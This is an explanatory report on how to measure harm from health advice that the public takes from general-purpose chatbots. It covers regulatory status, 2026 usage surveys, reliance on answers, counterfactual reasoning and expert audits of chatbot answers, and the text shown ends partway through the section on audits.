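# Measuring harm from AI advice that the public uses before it has been evaluated

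## AI advice in use before formal evaluation

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers for any use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best known. People use them to draft emails and write code, and also to ask about a rash, an eviction notice or a pension. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*. Many of them are lay users, who ask about their own or a relative's affairs and have no professional training in the matter.

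Formal evaluation means testing a product for a stated use, with a regulator, professional body or similar institution judging the results against a set standard. General-purpose chatbots reached the public without it. Their advice may do a great deal of good, but some of it is wrong, and a few of the people who act on wrong advice may end up worse off than if they had never asked. Finding and counting those people is difficult, partly because the public was using the chatbots before any formal evaluation took place.

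### The order of events

A company has to test a new medicine before selling it. It gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to learn what doses people tolerate, then to small groups of patients, and then usually to hundreds or thousands more in trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Pharmacies stock the drug only after a regulator has reviewed the results and licensed it for named conditions at named doses. Surveillance is still necessary after that because trials are too small to catch rare effects. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a three-in-four chance of showing no cases.

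By the time a drug is sold, doctors know what it is for and, from the comparison group, how similar patients fare without it. Investigators can use this information to assess later reports of injury.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a general conversation tool, and the public began using it for medical questions. Researchers started testing its medical answers afterwards. Each group used its own questions and scoring method on whatever model was current, and OpenAI kept changing the models. In July 2026, free users who asked ChatGPT about their health got GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as its strongest model for health. A result for one of these models may not hold for the other, let alone for a later model.

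The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is weighing whether to accept more uncertainty about medical AI before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026. An FDA pilot scheme already lets some companies collect data from real patients without the usual authorisation. In Britain an independent commission has recommended staged authorisation, similar to a learner driver's L-plates, with continuous monitoring throughout a device's use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the plan, and the government has yet to respond. Accepting less evidence before sale is reasonable if somebody collects the missing evidence afterwards. But these measures are for medical devices, a legal category that mostly excludes general-purpose chatbots.

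### Intended use

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A kitchen knife can dig out a splinter, and no regulator treats it as a surgical instrument. British law defines a device as an article that someone intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, as MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* explains. (The MHRA is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK regulator.)

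MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) was an early application of that definition to chatbots. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer intends it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims for it. If the developer builds or adapts it for medicine, or claims that it can serve a medical purpose, it is probably a device, and the developer then needs clinical evidence. The test, as stated there, does not depend on how many people ask the model about their symptoms.

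American law allows broader evidence of what a product is intended for. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), part of the device labelling rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, bases intended use on the firm's "objective intent". Evidence of that intent can include advertising, the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution, and the firm's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. However, the FDA may not infer a new intended use solely from a firm's knowledge that health care providers are using an already authorised or exempt device in that way. This exception does not cover a person at home asking ChatGPT about chest pain, because that person is not a health care provider and ChatGPT is not an authorised device. So on the wording of the rule, OpenAI's own published counts of health users could be evidence that ChatGPT is intended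 for medical use.

Commercial chatbots could be regulated as medical devices, but the FDA has not taken that approach. Other parts of device law also matter, including an exemption for wellness products. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, commercial chatbots were outside the agency's purview and none of the more than 1,500 AI devices it had authorised used generative AI, the technology that produces a chatbot's text. On 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in devices. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states plainly that the discussion paper proposes no change of policy. The law firm Katten notes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that the paper also starts from products that already meet the legal definition of a device. The agency received hundreds of comments, and according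 to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, the policy itself was still to come in November.

There is a decent case for judging products by intended use, but the approach suits thermometers, whose makers decide what they do, better than it suits language models. If actual use settled the matter, search engines and home encyclopaedias would also be medical devices, and no firm can prove a product safe for every possible use. But a language model's output does not always follow its maker's intent, as the UK regulator recorded in MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from its test programme for medical AI. The FDA has also listed unclear boundaries of intended use among the risks of generative AI, according to the law firm Hall Render in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Luis Gil Abinader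 of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

### Rules for legal and financial advice

Law and finance have no equivalent of the device licence. Their rules mostly govern who may give advice, and nobody tests the advice before a client hears it. American states forbid people from practising law without a licence, and courts deciding what counts as practice often ask whether someone applied the law to another person's particular facts. Firms that recommend investments to clients for pay must register with a financial regulator or obtain its authorisation. These rules are backed by qualifications, duties to the client, complaints procedures and, as a last resort, the power to strike an adviser off.

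Legislators wrote licensing laws with human advisers and firms in mind, and the laws fit chatbots badly because a chatbot has no licence to lose. Suppose a tenant pastes in an eviction notice and the chatbot replies that she has ten days to respond. The company can argue that it isn't practising law because it is closer to the publisher of a self-help book, which needs no licence. But the chatbot read the tenant's own notice and worked out her deadline, as a human adviser would, which suggests that the company does need one.

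Companies have tried to use contracts to restrict what advice people seek from AI. OpenAI's usage policy, updated in late 2025, bars people from using its products for medical advice or other advice that requires a professional licence, as the legal news service Law360 reported. The clause may help the company in court, but it is not a believable description of how people use ChatGPT.

### The health features of 2026

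In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026), OpenAI announced a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps. It said that over 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The July figure of more than 300 million suggests rapid growth, if OpenAI counted in the same way both times.

Microsoft followed on 12 March with Copilot Health, which uses data from wearable devices and records from more than 50,000 American hospitals and other providers. *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* (Nolan, 2026) described Microsoft as racing OpenAI and Anthropic to become the first place consumers turn to for health care.

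OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT Health was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) states that Microsoft's product is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, which closely follows the statutory definition of a device. The same announcement presents Copilot Health as a step towards "medical superintelligence", with the breadth of a general physician and the depth of a specialist, though Microsoft promises rigorous clinical evaluation before it adds such features. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 Instant had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. A person with chest pain needs that judgement, whether or not the company calls it diagnosis.

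The law firm Bristows reports in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* that the UK regulator treats disclaimers such as "not for diagnosis" as a kind of safety warning and expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse as well. That guidance covers software that writes up doctors' consultations. A chatbot's maker doesn't have to meet the same expectation while its product stays outside the device rules.

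The companies do test their systems. OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians over two years and scores its models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations marked against criteria written by doctors. By July, it had reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. This is serious work, and a better test than exam questions. However, OpenAI built the test itself, and the scores measure the quality of answers, not what users did after reading them. An outside auditor has certified Microsoft's management of its system under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI, but the certificate does not establish that the system's medical advice is sound.

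In OpenAI's trial, people who had access to the separate health space held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, because questions came up while they were planning meals or looking for recipes. A researcher who measured harm only in the health space would therefore have missed most of the health advice. OpenAI responded to this pattern by letting ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

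### From hazard to harm

A man who feels tightness in his chest after dinner might ask a chatbot whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot might reply that it is probably heartburn and he can see how he feels in the morning.

If he is having a heart attack, that reply is a *hazard*, meaning something that could hurt him, even if he ignores it and calls an ambulance. *Exposure* is the number of people, conversations or decisions where AI advice could cause harm, and he adds to it by asking. *Reliance* means acting on the advice, which includes deciding not to act. He has relied on the reply if he goes to bed because of it.

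Suppose he follows the advice and reaches hospital six hours late with a damaged heart. This is an *adverse event*, a bad outcome that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. It is also a *harm* if it is worse than the outcome he would have had without the AI advice, which nobody saw. He might have phoned his daughter, who would have driven him straight to the emergency department, in which case the reply delayed his treatment by six hours. But if he would have taken an antacid and gone to bed anyway, the answer was just as wrong but did no extra damage to his heart.

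Chatbots can also be too cautious. If a chatbot sends everyone with heartburn to hospital, they lose a night's sleep and, in the United States, may face a large bill. When a chatbot persuades a reluctant man to go to hospital and doctors catch his heart attack early, no adverse event follows and the benefit is hard to detect.

ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, issued the best-known warning on the subject when it ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among its ten health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* lists incident investigations, reporting databases and the organisation's own device tests as sources for all ten entries. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard Report* adds member surveys and literature reviews.

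The evidence about chatbots that ECRI has described publicly consists mainly of wrong answers. Its staff asked an unnamed chatbot whether a return electrode could go over a patient's shoulder blade. This electrode is a pad that carries current safely out of the body during surgery with an electrical cutting tool. The chatbot approved the placement, which could burn a patient. No patient was involved in the test, and the question is one that would arise in surgery rather than at home. ECRI's concern extends to clinicians and hospital buyers as well as the public. It tested only common general-purpose chatbots and left out ChatGPT Health, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts.

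ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* ranks chatbots above tubes that staff connect to the wrong line, which are fifth. For the tubes, ECRI cites deaths from liquid food that went into a vein. For chatbots, it reports test answers that "could lead to patient or staff harm". The order reflects how ECRI ranks hazards, which the Betsy Lehman Center notes is by urgency and not necessarily by how often or how badly they have hurt people. Chatbots have been adopted quickly with little oversight, and ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, worries that people stop questioning a tool that feels helpful and definitive. Those are good reasons to warn the public early, but the ranking doesn't estimate how many people chatbots have injured.

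Measuring harm from AI advice requires finding the people it has injured. *Passive surveillance* means collecting reports that people choose or are required to send in. For example, a cardiologist who learns that a heart attack patient had consulted a chatbot might report it to an authority, if one accepts such reports. Drug safety has relied heavily on this kind of reporting for decades. *Active surveillance* means looking for cases without waiting for reports. A research team might search hospital records for heart attack patients who arrived late and ask each of them what they had consulted beforehand, or a company might follow up with users who had asked about chest pain. Both methods require someone to connect the injury to the chatbot conversation, which the treating doctor may never learn about.

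If chatbot advice seriously harmed one in a million of the people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week, it would harm about 300 people a week. They would be spread across the world's hospitals, and few doctors would ever see two of them. Drug makers have to look for harm before they sell a medicine, whereas the search for harm from AI advice begins when hundreds of millions of people are already using it. If evaluation comes after adoption, it has to address what would show that the advice is hurting people and how soon anyone would know.

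## Exposure and reliance: who asks chatbots about health and who acts on the answer

Roughly a third of American adults say they have asked a chatbot about their health. The figure depends heavily on the question, and a single survey from October 2025 can yield either 22% or about 40%. A smaller group say they then skipped a doctor's visit or changed a medicine. Everyone who asks is exposed, but wrong advice causes harm mostly when people rely on it, so surveys need to measure both exposure and reliance.

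### Surveys of use

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June. It asked whether they ever use a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and showed the 51% who said yes a list of eight health reasons for using one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of all adults use chatbots for at least one of these reasons. A quarter use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

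In an earlier Pew survey on how often people get health information from seven sources, chatbots ranked last. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues found that 22% of adults used them at least sometimes, compared with 85% for health care providers and 60% for websites such as WebMD (*Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, 2026).

Three other American surveys cover the same months. KFF (2026), a nonprofit that researches health policy, found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their health in the past year. 29% had asked about their physical health and 16% about their mental health, with some overlap. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* put the share at 25%, based on a survey by the polling company Gallup and West Health, a group of health care nonprofits. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reported 32% in December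 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. Rock Health is a venture fund for digital health companies, so it has an interest in the trend, though its figure is no higher than KFF's.

King's College London asked a narrower question in Britain and found that 15% of the public had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service (King's Health Partners, 2026).

| Survey | Dates | Adults (margin of error) | Question | Result |
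|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, Kikuchi and colleagues | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US (±1.8 points) | "Ever use" chatbots for any of eight listed health reasons | 34% |
| King's College London, King's Health Partners | 24–30 March 2026 | 2,093 UK | Used a chatbot for health advice instead of a GP or NHS service | 15% |
| KFF | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US (±3 points) | Sought health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
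| Rock Health | 1–23 December 2025 | 8,000 US | Ever used a chatbot for any of four kinds of health information | 32% |
| West Health-Gallup, Raynes and Maese | 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 US (±2.1 points) | Have used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| Pew, Pasquini and colleagues | 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 US | How often they get health information from chatbots | 22% at least sometimes |

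### Why the figures differ

In Pew's October survey, 7% of adults said they got health information from chatbots often or extremely often, 15% sometimes, 18% rarely and 59% never. The headline figure of 22% excludes those who answered "rarely". Including them brings the share to about 40%, which is higher than the share Pew found eight months later.

Use is unlikely to have fallen between the surveys. The June survey asked its health question only of people who had already said they use chatbots. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash last winter and hasn't opened it since might well answer no to "Do you ever use", and Pew would then not have asked them the health question.

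The Gallup survey, which asked about particular topics as well as health in general, contains a stranger gap. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* reports that 24% of all adults had asked an AI tool about nutrition or exercise in the past 30 days, and 23% about physical symptoms. Raynes and Maese report the same answers as 59% and 58% of recent users. If 24% of adults make up 59% of recent users, recent users are about 41% of adults. The same calculation for symptoms, side effects, diagnoses, medical results and mental health gives figures within two points of that.

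About 40% of adults had apparently asked AI about their health in the past month, but only 25% had ever done so, and these figures can't both be right. Questions about food may explain the discrepancy, because many people would not count asking about a high-protein breakfast as seeking healthcare advice until they saw "nutrition" on a list. The time period has also caused confusion. *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS, reported the one-quarter figure as use in the past 30 days, but Raynes and Maese gave no time limit.

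Question wording also affects who gets counted. KFF and Gallup asked about "information or advice", which includes people who only wanted to know what a statin is. They also asked about AI tools in general, many of which are not chatbots. West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)* reports that 61% of recent users had used a general conversational tool such as ChatGPT and 55% had used AI built into a web search. Respondents could pick both. Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025) reported that 24% of 2,000 patients turned to AI and social media for health guidance, but this figure is nearly useless for estimating chatbot use because it combines the two sources.

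How pollsters recruit people could also affect the results. Gallup recruits its panel at random and posts a paper questionnaire to members without regular internet access. KFF reached about a quarter of its sample through prepaid mobile numbers. Rock Health matched its respondents to the census on age, income and other traits, but they all answered in English on their own computers or phones. The King's survey used an online panel network, according to Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. People who answer surveys online probably use chatbots more than people who are rarely online, and weighting by age and income won't fully correct for that. Still, Rock Health and KFF both got 32% using different methods, so the choice of question looks like the bigger problem.

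The best evidence of growth comes from pollsters who repeated a question. The share in Rock Health's survey doubled in a year. KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The difference between one pollster's 25% and another's 34% is very weak evidence of a trend.

### Users, conversations and decisions

Chatbot companies can count use directly instead of relying on people's memory. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that health questions made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or at least 200 million people, asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million asked each day.

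These figures are consistent. Forty million people a day adds up to 280 million daily visits a week, so the 200 million weekly users each asked on about 1.4 days on average. OpenAI also reported billions of messages a week. Two billion would average ten per weekly user.

Later figures are harder to interpret. On 18 June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported 230 million people a week, the same number as in January. Five weeks later, the company reported more than 300 million. It seems more likely that the June announcement repeated an old number than that use grew by 30% in just over a month.

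eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) misreported 300 million people as 300 million questions, and Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* misreported a worldwide daily total as an American one. In *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah wrote that Microsoft handles over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing search and Copilot. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 40 million people a day, because one person may ask several questions and many of Microsoft's may be ordinary searches.

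A case in OpenAI's January report shows why it matters whether a study counts users, conversations or decisions. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost some of her vision. The family put it down to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and her mother checked her blood pressure and went to hospital. This case would add one person in California to a count of users, but it could add one or a dozen to a count of conversations, depending on how often Santoso came back with questions. Her mother made the one urgent decision, whether to go to hospital, and may never have opened ChatGPT.

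Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, used a language model to classify more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or the care of a condition, and one in seven of those concerned somebody else, such as a child or a parent. Another 11.6% were research or academic work, including exam preparation, which puts nobody's health at immediate risk. The largest group, about 41%, asked for general information. As the researchers point out, some of these people were surely asking about themselves, since people usually have a personal reason to ask a question like "what does high cholesterol mean".

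A conversation count includes many exchanges that could not harm a patient, and it gives extra weight to people who ask often. A user count treats someone who asks once about vitamins the same as someone who manages her insulin with ChatGPT. Counting decisions comes closest to measuring reliance, but a company's logs usually stop when the user closes the app, so most evidence about those decisions comes from surveys.

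OpenAI's own survey found that three in five American adults had used AI for their health in the past three months, a much higher share than in the other surveys. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that the research behind OpenAI's report included a survey of ChatGPT users. If the figure came from that survey, it can't be generalized to all American adults.

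### Who asks, and why

Younger adults are more likely to ask chatbots about health. In Pew's June survey, 44% of people under 30 used chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Results by income differ across the surveys. Pew found that 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults used them, while Rock Health found no meaningful difference and KFF's May poll found that about three in ten did at every income level.

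The reasons differ much more clearly by income. Among KFF's AI health users, 65% called quick or immediate information a major reason, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. About one in five gave the cost of care as a major reason, and a similar share had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, a third cited cost.

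Gallup found a wider gap between the lowest and highest income groups. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports that 32% of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Even if both groups use chatbots equally often, the same wrong answer is more dangerous to poor users because they may have nobody to check it with, while well-off users are likely to have a doctor who can catch the mistake.

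The pattern by age is similar. In KFF's poll, 38% of users under 30 said that having no regular provider or appointment was a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. These subgroups are small, because KFF interviewed only 458 AI health users in all. The margin of error is six points for the whole group and wider for the under-30s. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a 32-point gap, but it could explain a gap of eight points.

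British users, whose health service doesn't bill them, gave reasons other than cost for asking chatbots about health. IET's *One in seven turning to AI chatbots for health advice* lists convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and doubt that the problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). A quarter cited long waits for NHS services.

Clinic opening hours also matter, though perhaps less than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI reports that seven in ten American health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm, but 15 of every 24 hours fall outside that window, and more if clinics close at weekends. Gallup asked about this more directly, and 42% of recent users said they had wanted help outside normal business hours.

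### What people did next

Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas, told the Associated Press that she asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. She would count as a user in every survey above. It is harder to tell whether she has skipped care, because she might not have called her doctor about nausea anyway.

KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later saw or spoke to a doctor or other provider, and 42% did not. For mental health the proportions were reversed. The 42% who did not follow up about their physical health amount to about 12% of all adults, but this figure includes people whose questions did not need a doctor, such as how much fibre is in an apple. It also excludes people who delayed care, such as a man who waits three weeks with a lump before seeing his doctor.

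Gallup's question comes much closer to measuring reliance. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 14 per cent of recent users said something they learned from AI had kept them away from a provider they "otherwise would have seen". The question leaves respondents to judge what would have happened without the AI.

West Health's release adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider". That is probably a misreading. The question offered only yes and no, and 14% and 84% together cover nearly everyone, so the 84% appear to be the people who answered no. They would include anyone who was well all month.

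The King's survey distinguishes using a chatbot instead of the NHS, which 15% of the public had done, from deciding against professional care because of something a chatbot said. Among people who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had made that decision, and 20% said the chatbot had not encouraged them to seek a professional opinion. If the 21% is a share of that 15%, it comes to about 3% of British adults. Many of the others in the 15% may have decided to avoid the GP before they consulted the chatbot, in which case its answer did not keep them away.

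Rock Health asked more broadly what users had done after consulting a chatbot. Most often, they looked for more information elsewhere (42%), while 40% consulted a doctor, nurse or other professional and 32% tried a new health behaviour. Most worryingly, 18% adjusted their medications, about 6% of everyone surveyed. Respondents could report several actions, so some of these people presumably had a doctor's agreement, but the published results don't separate them from people who changed a dose on their own.

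Relying on a chatbot can also lead people to seek care, as it did for Santoso's mother. In Gallup's survey, 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 46% felt more confident when talking to a provider. Rock Health's AI users reported using more of every type of health care than non-users did, although the two groups rated their health about the same. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health seem to do so in addition to getting medical care, and the minority who use it as a replacement are the ones to look for first.

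### From a percentage to a number of people

Gallup's survey allows an estimate of how many Americans skip care because of AI.

West Health puts the number of users at just over 66 million, or 25% of adults, which implies an adult population of about 265 million. The margin of error is 2.1 percentage points either way, so the range is roughly 61 to 72 million. This assumes that the people who answered resemble those who didn't, once Gallup has weighted the sample by age, sex and other characteristics.

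The second step is the share who skipped a visit, which was 14% of the 2,407 people who answered the question. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 ÷ 2,407), or 1.4 points, but weighting makes a survey less precise. Gallup's published margin for the full sample is about 1.6 times what the simple formula gives, and applying the same correction here widens the margin to about 2.2 points. If people answered accurately, the true share is probably between 11.8% and 16.2%.

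Multiplying 66 million by 14% gives about 9 million people, but Raynes and Maese published an estimate of 14 million. At 14%, that estimate requires about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults. This is close to the 40% implied by the list of topics, and the 2,407 people who answered were 43% of the sample before weighting. The estimate therefore seems to be based on the larger group of users, even though the article's headline share is 25%.

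| Users assumed | Low (11.8%) | Middle (14%) | High (16.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 million (25% of adults) | 7.8 million | 9.2 million | 10.7 million |
| 100 million (38% of adults) | 11.8 million | 14 million | 16.2 million |

The larger base is better because the people who answered the question about skipped visits appear to have come from it. But the choice of base changes the estimate by nearly 5 million, about twice as much as the margin of error on the 14% does, so the published margin alone makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

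Only 61% of recent users had used a general chatbot. If they were as likely to skip a visit as other recent users, about 8.5 million of the 14 million were chatbot users, and some of those may have acted on a search summary rather than a chatbot's answer. The estimate covers a single month, and multiplying it by twelve to get a yearly total would count a person who skips a visit every month as twelve people.

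Skipping a visit is also not harmful in itself. Many of these people would have paid a doctor only to confirm that they had a minor illness such as a cold. The survey did not include follow-up data on their health a month later.

### What users cannot report

Some people have read AI-written health advice without noticing. In KFF's February poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and many search engines now put an AI summary above the results. A person who reads only the summary may truthfully say she has never asked AI about her health. Even among recent users in Gallup's survey, 7% could not say what type of tool they had used.

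People remember older events less accurately. To answer a survey question about the past year, they may have to recall a two-minute exchange about heartburn and whether they saw a doctor because of it or despite it. People also tend to remember events as more recent than they were, so they may report conversations that took place before the period the survey covers. Gallup's 30-day limit reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent these dating errors.

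The hardest thing for users to report is whether the advice was good. Eleven per cent of recent users surveyed by Gallup said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. They were presumably less likely to follow that advice, and some may have mistakenly rejected sound advice. Anyone who received dangerous advice and believed it was safe would have answered no.

Satisfaction is no better as a test. In Pew's June survey, 95% of health users found chatbot information at least somewhat helpful, and in KFF's poll 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers about physical health. A man whose chatbot wrongly blames his chest pain on heartburn might be very satisfied with the quick, free and reassuring answer. Half of American adults told Pew in October that they find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people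 who used AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false, compared with 51% of others. They may have learned from experience, or they may use AI more because they trust their own judgment, but the poll did not test whether their confidence was justified.

Surveys also miss the people whom bad advice has hurt most, because those who have died cannot respond and those in intensive care are unlikely to.

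## Harm: from a wrong answer to a worse outcome

Suppose a woman has a sore, swollen calf, which could mean a pulled muscle or a blood clot. She asks a chatbot, which tells her to rest the leg. She misses the last line, which mentions clots, decides that nothing serious is wrong and cancels her doctor's appointment. If she has a clot, it may or may not travel to her lung over the following week.

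Her case has five steps: question, answer, understanding, action and outcome. Most methods of measuring harm observe only one of them. Gallup's survey recorded what people said they did. In an audit, experts grade only a chatbot's answers to a set list of questions. Researchers who give lay users a chatbot and a written case learn what those users understood and what they would choose to do. Hospital records contain the outcome but rarely the conversation. A case report can cover all five steps, but only for one patient, such as the man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about replacing table salt.

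Researchers have little evidence of what people actually do with AI advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that research on self-triage (deciding how urgently one needs care) relied largely on what people intended to do. Diaries can get closer to actual behaviour because they can record a decision soon after someone makes it. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), 25 patients with active health problems kept diaries for four weeks about their use of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other chatbots. That sample is far too small to estimate how often advice goes wrong.

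### Multiplying the links

Every rate in the following table is invented. The example follows a million people who ask a chatbot whether a new symptom can wait.

| Step | Invented rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a symptom can wait | | 1,000,000 |
| Get a wrongly reassuring answer | 5% | 50,000 |
| Understand it as reassurance | 80% | 40,000 |
| Stay at home because of it | 25% | 10,000 |
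| End up worse off than they would have been | 2% | 200 |

The chatbot gave 50,000 dangerous answers and harmed 200 people. The number harmed is calculated by multiplying rates, so an error in any one of them changes the result in proportion. If 10% of the people who stayed at home ended up worse off, instead of 2%, the chatbot would have harmed 1,000 people. If 1% of answers were wrongly reassuring, instead of 5%, it would have harmed 40.

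The estimate of harm is much less certain when several rates are uncertain at once. Suppose the rates of wrong answers, staying at home and ending up worse off could each be three times too high or too low. The number of people harmed could then be anywhere from 7 to 5,400. A perfect audit of the chatbot's answers would settle only the rate of wrong answers, leaving a range of 22 to 1,800.

Each rate also applies only to the people who reached that step. The 25% is a share of those who received a wrongly reassuring answer and believed it, and a general survey can't measure that share. Gallup's finding that 14% of recent users skipped a visit includes people whose chatbot correctly told them they had a cold. This chain doesn't cover every route to harm. Wrong doses, needless scares and benefits would each need a separate chain.

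### Worse than what?

Whether advice harmed someone depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to that person without it. This makes some cases that look simple hard to judge.

A woman with a chest infection asks a chatbot on Monday whether she needs a doctor. It tells her she has a cold, so she waits until Tuesday to see one, and the antibiotics work just as well. The wrong answer did her no lasting harm. A safety investigator might still record a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but was caught in time, because another patient might have waited a week. Anyone counting harms also has to decide whether an extra night of coughing is a worse outcome. If it is, nearly every delay counts as harm, and most of the cases counted will be trivial.

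Good advice can lead to a needless emergency visit that leaves someone slightly worse off. A man who goes to hospital with indigestion is worse off if he would otherwise have stayed at home. But if he is 60 and had pain across his chest, going was sensible, even though the tests found nothing. If his visit also delayed someone else's treatment, a count of harm to chatbot users will miss that delay.

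Harm from AI advice includes the harm that results when someone misreads good advice or forgets part of it, whoever is to blame. For example, a chatbot tells a father to take his feverish daughter to a doctor if she is no better in 24 hours, or at once if she becomes drowsy. He remembers only the 24 hours, so he waits when she becomes drowsy. An expert grading the answer would pass it, but the girl reaches hospital later than she would have if her father had phoned a nurse.

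When people have no doctor to ask, comparing a chatbot with a doctor can count advice that helped them as a failure. Suppose an uninsured man cuts his hand, and the chatbot tells him to clean the wound and watch for spreading redness but doesn't mention tetanus. A doctor would have done better, but without the chatbot he would have ignored the cut. When the redness spreads, he goes to a clinic because he knows what it means.

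A chatbot's wrong answer can leave people better off if they would otherwise have followed worse advice on social media. Suppose a woman is about to stop her blood pressure tablets because a TikTok video recommended a juice fast. The chatbot exaggerates the benefits of a supplement but persuades her to keep taking the tablets. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter thinks that people who switch from TikTok to ChatGPT or Gemini for health information are probably safer, because anyone can post almost anything on social media, whereas engineers should be able to reduce a chatbot's misinformation. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

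The same answer can therefore harm one reader and help another. The amount of harm can also change while the chatbot stays the same, for instance if search engines improve or a local clinic closes. A rate of harm means little unless researchers state what readers would have done without the chatbot.

### Audits of answers

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions. Ten were about cancer, ten about vaccines, and the rest about stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field graded the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic: 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. *BMJ Open* published the audit in April 2026.

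The researchers defined "problematic" broadly, as any answer that could plausibly lead a lay user to a treatment that might not work, or to harm if the user followed it without professional guidance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They picked fields where misinformation is common and worded their questions to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often problematic answers occur in ordinary use. The researchers acknowledged that their approach may have overstated how common such answers are.

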